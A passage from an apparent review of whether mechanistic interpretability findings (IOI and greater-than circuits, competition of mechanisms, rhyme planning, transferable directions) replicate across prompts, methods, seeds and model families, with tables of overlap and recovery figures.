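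These scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they appear. In the bracket model, real signals from another seed scored 0.976 to 0.990 after rotation, but random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real signals scored nearly as high, at 0.94 to 0.98. A high score may therefore show only that the signals have a similar overall spread in both networks. Checking whether a feature responds to the same text in both networks is more informative. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's responses in the two networks rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. Rotation clearly helps, but much of the difference remains unexplained, as McCann acknowledges.

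When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, the directions the autoencoders used to rebuild the signals matched closely without any rotation. Their average cosine similarity was above 0.9 in the middle layers (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). This is hard to reconcile with random rotation, which should leave almost no such match in 512 dimensions. The way the autoencoders were trained could explain the match. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites a survey which found that whether features recur across seeds depends on the autoencoder's training objective, its starting weights and the level of comparison.

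The theory in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise predicts that these choices affect agreement on single directions more than agreement on the wider subspaces that contain them.

Circuits are claims about a network's parts, and the most relevant results on them come from the bracket model. McCann took copies that shared their input and output weights and aligned them as closely as possible by reordering heads and neurons and rotating the space. The weights still differed by far more than the limit set in advance. The effects of removing each component in one network also correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in another, below the target of 0.99. So the parts that carry features can differ in importance between networks even if the features match after a rotation.

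The proposal also covers only networks with the same architecture, and the largest one in the study had about 70 million parameters. Models of different sizes usually have spaces with different numbers of dimensions, which a rotation can't connect. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected such models with affine maps, which can also stretch and shift the space, in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They found that small and large models learn similar spaces, but that features for meaning and features for structure differ noticeably in how they transfer.

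### Scoring an imagined replication

Suppose a team finds the IOI circuit in a 12-layer network, retrains the network with a new seed and looks for the circuit again. With invented results, the scores might be:

| Axis | First network | Retrained network | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Removing the name movers and their backups destroys the preference for "Mary" | The same | Yes |
| Developmental | Name movers appear after 5 billion tokens | After 7 billion tokens | Probably |
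| Positional | Name movers are in layers 9 and 10 | In layers 6 and 7 | No |
| Relational | Duplicate token heads and induction heads both detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads pass the signal on | Only induction heads detect it, and S-inhibition heads pass it on | Partly |
| Configurational | Name movers' weights lie in one region | In a different region, even after alignment | No |

The team's results replicate the original claim if it was that the network has heads that copy the remaining name, but count against it if it was that the network detects the repetition by two routes, as GPT-2 small does. The developmental verdict depends on whether a gap of 2 billion tokens is small enough, and Trott's framework doesn't include cut-offs. A congruity test wouldn't settle the matter either, because the team would first have to decide whether the duplicate token heads are an essential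 part of the network's method or a detail that the test can disrupt.

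## How much does a circuit change when the network stays the same?

Before researchers compare circuits across two networks, they need to know how much their results vary on one. Suppose the circuits found in two networks only half match. The networks may differ, but if searching the first network again with new prompts also yields a circuit that only half matches the original, the mismatch could come entirely from the search.

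When a paper calls a circuit "stable across seeds", the seeds may be training seeds or analysis seeds. Changing the training seed produces a new network, while changing the analysis seed only changes which prompts or samples the interpretability method uses. Stability across analysis seeds is therefore not evidence about retrained networks.

### How software picks out a circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. Many newer studies use software that scores every edge (a connection from one part's output to a later part's input) and keeps the most important ones. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the usual count, so patching them one at a time takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt.

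Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects together:

1. As in activation patching, run the model on the original and the corrupted sentence and save the signals from both.
2. Calculate the slope for each edge, which is how fast the logit difference changes when the signal along that edge changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes.
3. Multiply: score = (corrupted signal − original signal) × slope.
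4. Average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects.

If a signal drops from 2.0 to 0.5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6 logits. Real signals are lists of numbers, so the method adds up many such products. The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between 2.0 and 0.5, which may not be true. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points in between.

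Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one circuit. Two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges contain 24 distinct edges in total, so their index is 16/24, or 0.67. Circuits of different sizes can't score 1, even if one contains the other. A 5-edge circuit inside a 20-edge circuit scores 0.25.

### New prompts, different edges

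Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used these tools to measure how much circuits vary within one network. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement.

One study changed the prompts in three ways and searched for the circuit again each time. First, it used 100 bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the original prompts, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Second, it generated new sets of prompts for the same task, and third, it paraphrased the prompts.

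Average circuit overlap was 0.56 between bootstrap samples, 0.79 between new sets and 0.80 between paraphrased sets. The agreement prompts were not paraphrased, so these averages cover different cases. For the five combinations of model and task included in all three tests, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively.

The bootstrap results varied widely. Circuit error in this table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

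| Task | Model | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |

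Several of these rows provide little evidence about real mechanisms. The perfect score for agreement in GPT-2 small comes from a circuit with a single edge. Without that score, the average overlap falls from 0.56 to 0.50. The Llama circuits for IOI and agreement gave a different answer from the full model on at least 66% of prompts, so they are poor explanations whether or not they recur.

The greater-than circuits in Llama are harder to dismiss because they agreed with the model on about 79% of prompts, yet their overlap was only 0.42 and 0.33. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits had higher agreement and higher overlap. An overlap of 0.67 between circuits of about 20 edges means that roughly four edges change from one sample to the next.

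Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, but their small model is a GPT-2 and their larger ones are Llamas, so the difference could also come from the model family.

In GPT-2 small, an individual edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt even when measured exactly, with a standard deviation of about half its average. When EAP estimated the effects using its slope shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. So the network relies on an edge more for some prompts than for others, and the shortcut adds error. The final cut-off then makes small differences look large, because a slight change in an edge's measured effect can move it into or out of the circuit.

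### The choice of method matters too

Changing the settings can alter a circuit even more than changing the prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 5 and 20 edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 10% of prompts, but their overlap was only 0.042. The difference in size accounts for part of the low score, but the larger circuit also contains only one of the smaller circuit's five edges.

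Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small by varying the prompts and several settings at once. Of the 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only about half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits. The two most common edges ran from the layer 10 MLP to the output (92% of circuits) and from the layer 9 MLP to the layer 10 MLP (89%). Both fit the original account by Hanna and colleagues, in which the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 raise the probability of later years. The main part of that account is therefore consistent across most of the circuits, while many of the smaller connections depend on the analyst's choices.

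*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with a related method, relevance patching, on six tasks and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

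The circuits for different tasks overlap heavily because EAP-IG picks mostly the same MLP layers for every task. In these models, removing another task's EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. High overlap between two networks' circuits could therefore also be misleading if both circuits consist mainly of parts that the models use for every task.

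Stability also depends on the size of the circuit's components. When Li and Subramani traced a separate EAP-IG circuit for each prompt, about 89% of a circuit's heads and MLP layers typically also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the other prompts. When they traced individual neurons instead, the figure was about 4%.

### Second looks at two published circuits

In 2024, Miller and colleagues reanalyzed IOI and gave an early warning that faithfulness scores depend on choices such as which average replaces a disrupted head's output. Wang and colleagues calculated this average separately for each position in the sentence, from about seven examples per template.

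*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study by Franco and colleagues of whether the circuit changes with the prompt. The study traced IOI one prompt at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found that the circuits fell into groups according to the sentence template. A single name mover head could carry different internal signals in different templates while still performing its usual function. Averaging a circuit over many templates can hide these differences.

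For greater-than, the interpretability company Goodfire used a newer tool called a transcoder. This is an auxiliary network, trained separately for each model, that rewrites the model's internal computation in sparser, more readable units called features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a transcoder with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small. The researchers selected the features that were most influential on a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and then measured which end years each feature promoted for about 100 start years.

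Like the neurons in the original account, many of the features promoted later years and suppressed earlier ones. But one highly ranked feature mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even after a start year of 90. Another had an effect only when the start year was 11. Some features promoted even numbers or multiples of five, and one promoted low years, which works against the task.

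These differences don't refute the original circuit. Goodfire selected the features on one prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many, and using more prompts might have removed some of the odd features. Goodfire also measured each feature alone, with a technique designed for transformers that may not work as well on transcoders. Still, both studies used GPT-2 small, so none of the differences can come from its weights. A team that used the transcoder on a second network and compared its results with the original paper could easily have mistaken these differences for differences between the networks.

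### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits performed the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and the model has to continue with D. They built five sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were, including one mixed set. They drew three independent samples from each set and extracted a circuit from each sample in every model, for a total of 75 circuits.

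In the largest model, two circuits for the same type of word, rare or common, had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits for different types. In the smallest model, the figures were 0.795 and 0.763. Nearly all of the mismatch in the largest model therefore appears even when the type of word stays the same. With only one circuit extracted per type, the 0.366 might have looked like strong evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

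The circuits also worked about as well on each other's prompts as on their own. When the team tested a circuit on a different sample from the same condition, its accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own sample. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, but in the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered just 14%.

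Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy the answer from the prompt, and the other was to look it up in a table memorised during training. Separate experiments confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

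This is good evidence that two different lists of edges can describe one computation, at least for simple tasks. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. But all the comparisons were between circuits in the same network, so they don't show whether a retrained copy of Pythia would have the same core. The team also can't say how much of the variation comes from the search choosing edges arbitrarily and how much comes from networks having several independent routes to the answer.

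### Making the search more stable

*Certified Circuits* describes a way to remove the unstable parts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete a random selection of the examples, search for a circuit in what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a part only if it appears in nearly all of the resulting circuits. The method comes with a guarantee that the certified circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples, where

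r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

Here τ is the share of searches that must agree, and p is the chance of deleting each example. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the team used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95, which gives r = 9. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee for IOI covers nine changes to a set of 100 prompts, but a bootstrap sample of that size leaves out about 37 of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover the main test that Méloux and colleagues ran. The certified IOI circuit is also much larger than the circuits they studied, with roughly 4,200 edges (about 13% of those in GPT-2 small) compared with about 20.

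Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits overlap by more than 0.95 "across random seeds". The seeds changed only which images the software deleted during the analysis. The team ran the procedure 40 times on one trained image classifier, ResNet-101, with the same images each time. Each run combined 1,000 searches, so close agreement between runs is to be expected. The result shows that the procedure is repeatable on that classifier, but it doesn't cover GPT-2 small or any retrained network.

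### The spread within one network as a yardstick

Let W be the average similarity between repeated analyses of the same network, and B the average similarity between analyses of different networks. Given these results, B is evidence of a difference between networks only if it is clearly lower than W. For example, a B of 0.4 would suggest a real difference if W were 0.9, but not if W were also about 0.4.

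Researchers can't usually calculate B from lists of edges, because head 9.6 in one network has no fixed counterpart in another. They need a measure that applies to both, such as the number of heads that do a certain job. Suppose a search finds three name movers in the first network and five in the second. If repeated searches with new prompts find anywhere from three to five in each network, the original difference is not evidence that the networks differ. The congruity score of Sun and Toneva already makes this kind of comparison, setting the similarity between two networks against the similarity between variants of each one.

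Two circuits can be similar without sharing a task-specific mechanism, as the overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks shows. To claim that two networks solve IOI in the same way, researchers should therefore show that their IOI circuits are more similar to each other than to circuits for unrelated tasks.

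## What did later checks on other language models find?

When researchers tested published findings on other language models, the behaviour usually recurred, often through the same general method, but the exact heads, layers or positions in the text mostly changed. Most of these tests concern indirect object identification (IOI), so there is much less evidence about other findings.

### IOI in a larger GPT-2

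Wang and colleagues examined GPT-2 medium only briefly. Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit in that model using the original path patching procedure on 1,000 sentences. The model gave the right name the higher logit every time. Working backwards from the output, they found heads that copy names, then three inhibition heads, then induction and duplicate token heads, in the same order as in GPT-2 small.

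The exception is the negative head, 19.1, which helps the model here. It has a larger direct effect on the answer than any other head, and a mostly separate set of heads controls where it attends. The most influential head in the larger model therefore does something that the account of GPT-2 small doesn't include.

Merullo and colleagues also used the IOI account to predict the result of an intervention. They gave GPT-2 medium a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but didn't single out the wrong colours. According to the IOI account, forcing them to attend to the wrong colours should make the copying heads attend less to those colours. Intervening on the three inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and including the negative head raised it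 to 93.7%. Higher accuracy was expected because the researchers used the right answer to choose where the heads attended. The more informative result is that the copying heads, which the researchers hadn't altered, paid less attention to the wrong colours, as predicted.

### IOI in the Pythia models

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tested whether circuits survive further training and changes in model size. They ranked edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, using no more than 5% of the edges. They repeated the search at 154 checkpoints per model. The 80% threshold is fairly strict, but two circuits can both meet it even if a fifth of the performance in each case comes from outside the circuit. The IOI searches used only 70 sentences, so the lists of edges are probably less reliable than the broader results.

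To find out whether the models used the same algorithm, the team measured three steps separately. For each step they calculated

share = effect of disrupting the expected heads / effect of disrupting all heads that could act on that step.

The first step, working backwards, is the effect of name movers and copy suppression heads on the output. The second is the effect of S-inhibition heads on the name movers, and the third is the effect of induction and duplicate token heads on the S-inhibition heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act on the output. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly level for the rest of training.

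That is good evidence for a common outline, but where the share is just above 50%, heads that don't fit the account perform nearly half of the step. The 160-million-parameter Pythia also had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, so it lacked one of the two ways GPT-2 small detects the repeated name.

The heads that did a given job changed even within a single training run. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at around 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady. A list of heads from one checkpoint can therefore be wrong for a later one, although the model still solves the task in the same steps. Head 4.6 is in the fifth of 12 layers, much earlier than name movers such as 9.6 in GPT-2 small.

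Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of heads and MLP layers in its circuit was 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for choosing a gendered pronoun. In larger models, more heads seem to share each job, rather than each head doing a narrower one. These correlations come from only a few models, so only their direction deserves much weight.

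Copy suppression explains why heads of one type can help in one model and hurt in another. Copy suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is already likely to predict, and they lower the logits of those words. In GPT-2 small, this mostly lowers the logit of the right name. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates when the signal reaches these heads, and the heads lower the logit of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one. The heads may follow the same rule in both families but produce different results because the earlier layers pass them different signals. The negative head in GPT-2 medium also helps, so the exception among these models is GPT-2 small, on which the standard account is based.

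Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be specific to the Pythia family.

### IOI in newer families

The tests on newer models support a looser claim. The shared subspace that Schiffman looked for in six models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, is a "core", a small set of directions in a model's internal signals that the task depends on. Let H be a table of the signals at one layer, with one row per prompt, and J a table of slopes, which measure how sensitive the model's answer is to each signal. The method factorises the product

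H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

and uses the largest values in Σ to pick directions along which the signals vary a lot and the answer responds strongly. A core is sufficient if the model still does the task when only those directions remain, and necessary if removing them brings performance close to chance.

For indirect object identification (IOI), each model had two cores, and a linear rule linking the first to the second carried over from one model family to another. For subject-verb agreement, flipping a single direction was enough to make the models use plural verbs with singular subjects, and singular verbs with plural subjects, throughout freely generated text.

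Two linked stages fit the account in which a model first detects the repeated name and then copies the other one. But the cores don't show which heads carry out these stages, so we can't tell from this study whether Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5 has name movers or S-inhibition heads.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for IOI circuits directly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuits it found had high faithfulness scores, but the scores depended on how the sentences were worded. In one comparison, a circuit found on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" scored 0.87 on such sentences but 0.54 when the first two names were swapped. A circuit found on the swapped sentences scored above 0.9 on both kinds. A team that searched with only one kind of sentence could therefore conclude either that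 the model needs a separate circuit for each word order or that it doesn't, depending on which kind it used.

### Greater-than

Merullo and colleagues also traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 medium with 200 prompts, as a comparison case for their work on IOI. They found that, as in GPT-2 small, attention heads moved the start year and MLP layers did most of the comparison. The main MLPs were in the last third of both networks, in layers 17 to 23 of 24 in GPT-2 medium and layers 8 to 11 of 12 in GPT-2 small.

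In the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues confirmed that the circuits contain induction heads and successor heads. Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in most models, and the ability to give a later year followed immediately. As with IOI, individual heads changed roles. Head 5.9, the main successor head in Pythia-160M, lost that role near the end of training just as head 11.0 gained it.

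There is less evidence for the greater-than explanation than for the IOI one, because Tigges and colleagues didn't run their three-step test on greater-than. They concentrated on attention heads, because researchers understand the general behaviour of heads better than that of MLPs. But in the original explanation the MLPs make the comparison, and neither follow-up examined how.

### Recalled facts against copied text

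In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied prompts that contradict something a model has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact ("Apple") or copy the false statement ("Google"). They reported that in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, a few attention heads determine the outcome, mainly by promoting or suppressing the copied word.

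Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, first repeated the work on those two models and then tried Llama 3.1 8B. Without the false statement, the right word was the top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had described the prompts as ones that each model completes correctly. If a model doesn't recall the fact, recall can't compete with copying, so nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts couldn't test the claim. Dotsinski and colleagues therefore had to pool the prompts and filter them again for each model before starting their experiments.

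On the repaired data, most of the original findings held. Attention layers mattered more than MLP layers in both models, and a few heads dominated. When the researchers increased the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false word fivefold in GPT-2 small, factual answers rose from 5% to 46% of the total. Wang and colleagues called these two heads negative name movers in the IOI circuit, and they do a similar job here by suppressing a word that has already appeared. The claim that factual information builds up at the subject of the sentence ("iPhone") did not fully hold, because in Pythia the information was strongest around the words that follow the subject ("was developed by").

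Llama 3.1 8B also showed competition between the two answers, but its heads were much less specialised. Only one head strongly favoured the copied word, and the heads that favoured the fact were more spread out. The researchers switched off the copied-word head and, separately, multiplied the attention of the two strongest factual heads by five. Neither change had much effect, and factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%.

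Llama may spread this job over more heads, or the method may have missed the right ones. Dotsinski and colleagues found the heads with the logit lens, which converts a model's signals partway through the network directly into next-word scores, skipping the remaining layers. Other researchers have found the lens unreliable in larger models. In Llama, it showed almost no activity for the first 15 layers and then a jump in the last layer that accounted for about half of the final scores, which suggests it was missing something. Pythia 6.9B is nearly as large and gave clear results, so size alone is a poor explanation for the unclear results in Llama.

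The team also found a second fault in the data, which affects even the result for GPT-2 small. More than half of the prompts were about cars or computers, and the product names often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". For these prompts, a strong signal at the subject could come from the company's name. Changing the two heads made factual answers more common than copied ones in only three subject areas, all related to vehicles, computers or telecommunications. Testing a second network on the same prompts would not have exposed this fault, because the prompts would still have contained the answers.

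### Rhyme planning

The best-known finding from a commercial model dates from 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it replied with a line ending in "rabbit". They reported that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. Suppressing those features and injecting one for "green" changed the ending only when they did it at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

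Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the whole experiment, because the model's weights and the transcoder are not public. The follow-ups therefore used other models, and they tested different parts of the claim.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In forward planning, as the paper defines it, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits.

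The first test involved a very short plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Transcoders revealed features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

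Hanna and Ameisen tested couplets using 985 opening lines. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, features at the end of the first line represent its sound, such as "-ayed". Near the end of the second line, other features make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve that sound.

The researchers then suppressed the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted one from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended the next line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the line written under this intervention, but the new rhyme was no more likely to follow than it was after the original line. The intervention had changed the line's ending without making the rest of the line fit it better. A minority of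 the 14-billion-parameter model's circuits contained features for a specific upcoming word, which may support planning over short phrases such as "in the night".

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the original claim about the newline in four smaller models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models) with six public transcoders, in seven combinations. The paper, from September 2026, splits the original result into three claims:

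- **Position specificity:** the intervention works at only one position in the text.
- **Site identity:** that position is the newline, well before the rhyme.
- **Plan representation:** features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone isn't evidence of planning, because an intervention that works only when applied immediately before the rhyme could change the next word even if the model doesn't plan any of its endings.

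Jacopin also had to use a different method to find features. Lindsey and colleagues began with a finished line and traced which features contributed to its last word. The tools for this weren't available for Jacopin's transcoders, so Jacopin searched all the features for ones that directly raise the logits of words with a certain rhyme. That search is good at finding features that promote a rhyming word as the next output, but it can miss a plan stored in some other form.

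The first claim held in all seven combinations, but the effective position was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyming word (in one combination, one token earlier). The effect was large enough to change what the model wrote in only two combinations. The injected word's probability rose to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama but stayed below 0.01 in the others. Random features also had their greatest effect at the last token, though that effect was far smaller. So the position is probably just where any intervention has the most influence on the next word.

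Jacopin found no support for the second and third claims. Intervening at the newline didn't affect the rhyme, and rhyme-related features were no more common there than elsewhere. These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which arguably left the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also cut the prompts off at the newline and let the models write the whole last line, 8,640 times. With one of the Gemma transcoders, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. The line ended in the injected rhyme in 38 cases, compared with 21 without intervention, and the increase came from lines that repeated the injected word.

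In a last experiment, which didn't use transcoders, Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Replacing the entire signal at the newline with the one from the other poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. This is the best answer to the worry about how Jacopin found features, but it covers only Gemma, because Llama rhymed too rarely on the poems the test required. The experiment also left the original rhyming word in place. If small models attend to that word when they reach the end of the next line, as the Qwen3 models seem to, the signal at the newline would not affect the rhyme.

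Jacopin calls the outcome a boundary condition, meaning a limit on where the original finding applies, and says explicitly that it is not a refutation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than the models in the study, and planning may only appear above a certain size. The Qwen3 results fit this explanation, because forward planning of rhymes was clearest at 8 and 14 billion parameters. But Jacopin's experiments can't test it, and the transcoders differed as well as the model sizes. The public transcoders had far fewer features than Anthropic's, and swapping the transcoder changed the size of the effect by up to six orders of magnitude.

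Jacopin says Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning, but they reproduced only the forward part. None of these open models has shown the full result, in which the planned word also shapes the line leading up to it. If size is the reason, 14 billion parameters is too few, at least in the Qwen3 family.

### Directions carry over better than circuits

The record is better for a simpler kind of finding, a single direction in a model's internal signals. Many interpretability tools consist of one such direction. For example, researchers build a correctness direction by averaging the difference between the signals for right and wrong answers to a set of questions. They can then score a new answer by how far its signal lies along that direction.

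Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, a paper from November 2026, tested whether a direction built in one model works in another. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the first model's signals to the second's. They then passed the direction through the map and measured

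recovery = (accuracy with the carried direction − baseline) / (accuracy with the model's own direction − baseline).

The baseline is the model's accuracy without any direction. Gemma-2-9B's own direction raised its accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 64% to 85%. A carried direction with 88% recovery would raise it to about 82%. For sentiment, the team reported raw accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Chance is 50%, and the models' own directions averaged 89.5%.

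| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

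TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A negative recovery means the direction did worse than the baseline. The ARC average is the least certain, with a 95% interval of 66% to 101% even for the best map.

The prompts used to fit the map clearly matter a great deal. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without any candidate answers, whereas the correctness direction applies to a question followed by an answer. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score, c, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a direction the map's training prompts cover. If the two models' signals are related linearly on those prompts, the expected angle θ between the carried direction and the model's own satisfies

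sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With full coverage, the angle is zero. Adding task prompts raised the average coverage for ARC from 0.58 to 0.83.

A failed transfer between two models may only mean that researchers fitted the linear map between them on the wrong prompts. A successful transfer shows that both models hold similar information in a form that a linear map can translate, but not that they compute it with similar parts. Armstrong and colleagues note that they didn't test circuits or sparse features. For example, directions carried over well to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but in the base model Dotsinski and colleagues could not find the specialised heads they expected.

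### What carried over

In this table, "site" means the layer or text position where the original study located the main step. It doesn't include individual head numbers.

| Finding and new network | Behaviour | Algorithm | Component types | Exact site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 medium | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the negative head helps | Roughly |
| IOI in Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but no duplicate token heads in 160M | No, and heads change during training |
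| IOI in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 (Schiffman) | Yes | Partly, as two linked stages | Not tested | Not tested by layer |
| Greater-than in GPT-2 medium | Yes | Yes, in outline | Yes | Roughly |
| Greater-than in Pythia | Yes | Not tested step by step | Yes, for attention heads | Not tested |
| Facts against copying in Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Partly | Weakly | Partly |
| Rhyme planning in Qwen3 8B and 14B | Yes, about half the time or more | Forward planning only | Mostly features for sounds, not words | Roughly |
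| Rhyme planning in four smaller models | Only with suitable prompts | Not found | Not found | No |

The findings in this table are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a replication rate. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do and that others had already explained, which favours simple and well-established mechanisms. Jacopin chose rhyme planning because it yields a precise prediction about one position, so a failure is easier to see. Every check needed a model with public weights, and most built on prompts or code that the original researchers had released. Findings that nobody has tried to repeat could hold up better or worse than these, and the table doesn't show which.

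## What happens when researchers train many copies of a network?

Copies of a network that differ only in their random training seed give the cleanest cross-network test. Most of these tests use tasks from pure mathematics and networks small enough that researchers can train hundreds of them. In the best-known case, the copies shared several properties, but three teams each explained them differently.

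### Two explanations of one design

The task is to combine two rearrangements of a row of objects. For example, swapping the first two places in the row 1 2 3 gives 2 1 3, and then swapping the last two gives 2 3 1. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives 3 1 2, so the order matters. A row of five objects has 120 rearrangements, which form a group called S5. A group is a set where combining any two members gives another member and every member can be undone. The network receives arbitrary labels for two of the 120 rearrangements, without the row itself, and has to predict the label of their combination.

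These networks are far simpler than language models. The main ones have a single hidden layer, in which each neuron computes

output = max(0, L(x) + R(y)),

where x and y are the two rearrangements and L and R are tables of learned numbers. The network scores each of the 120 possible answers by a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. An explanation has to say what is in the tables and why the right answer gets the highest score.

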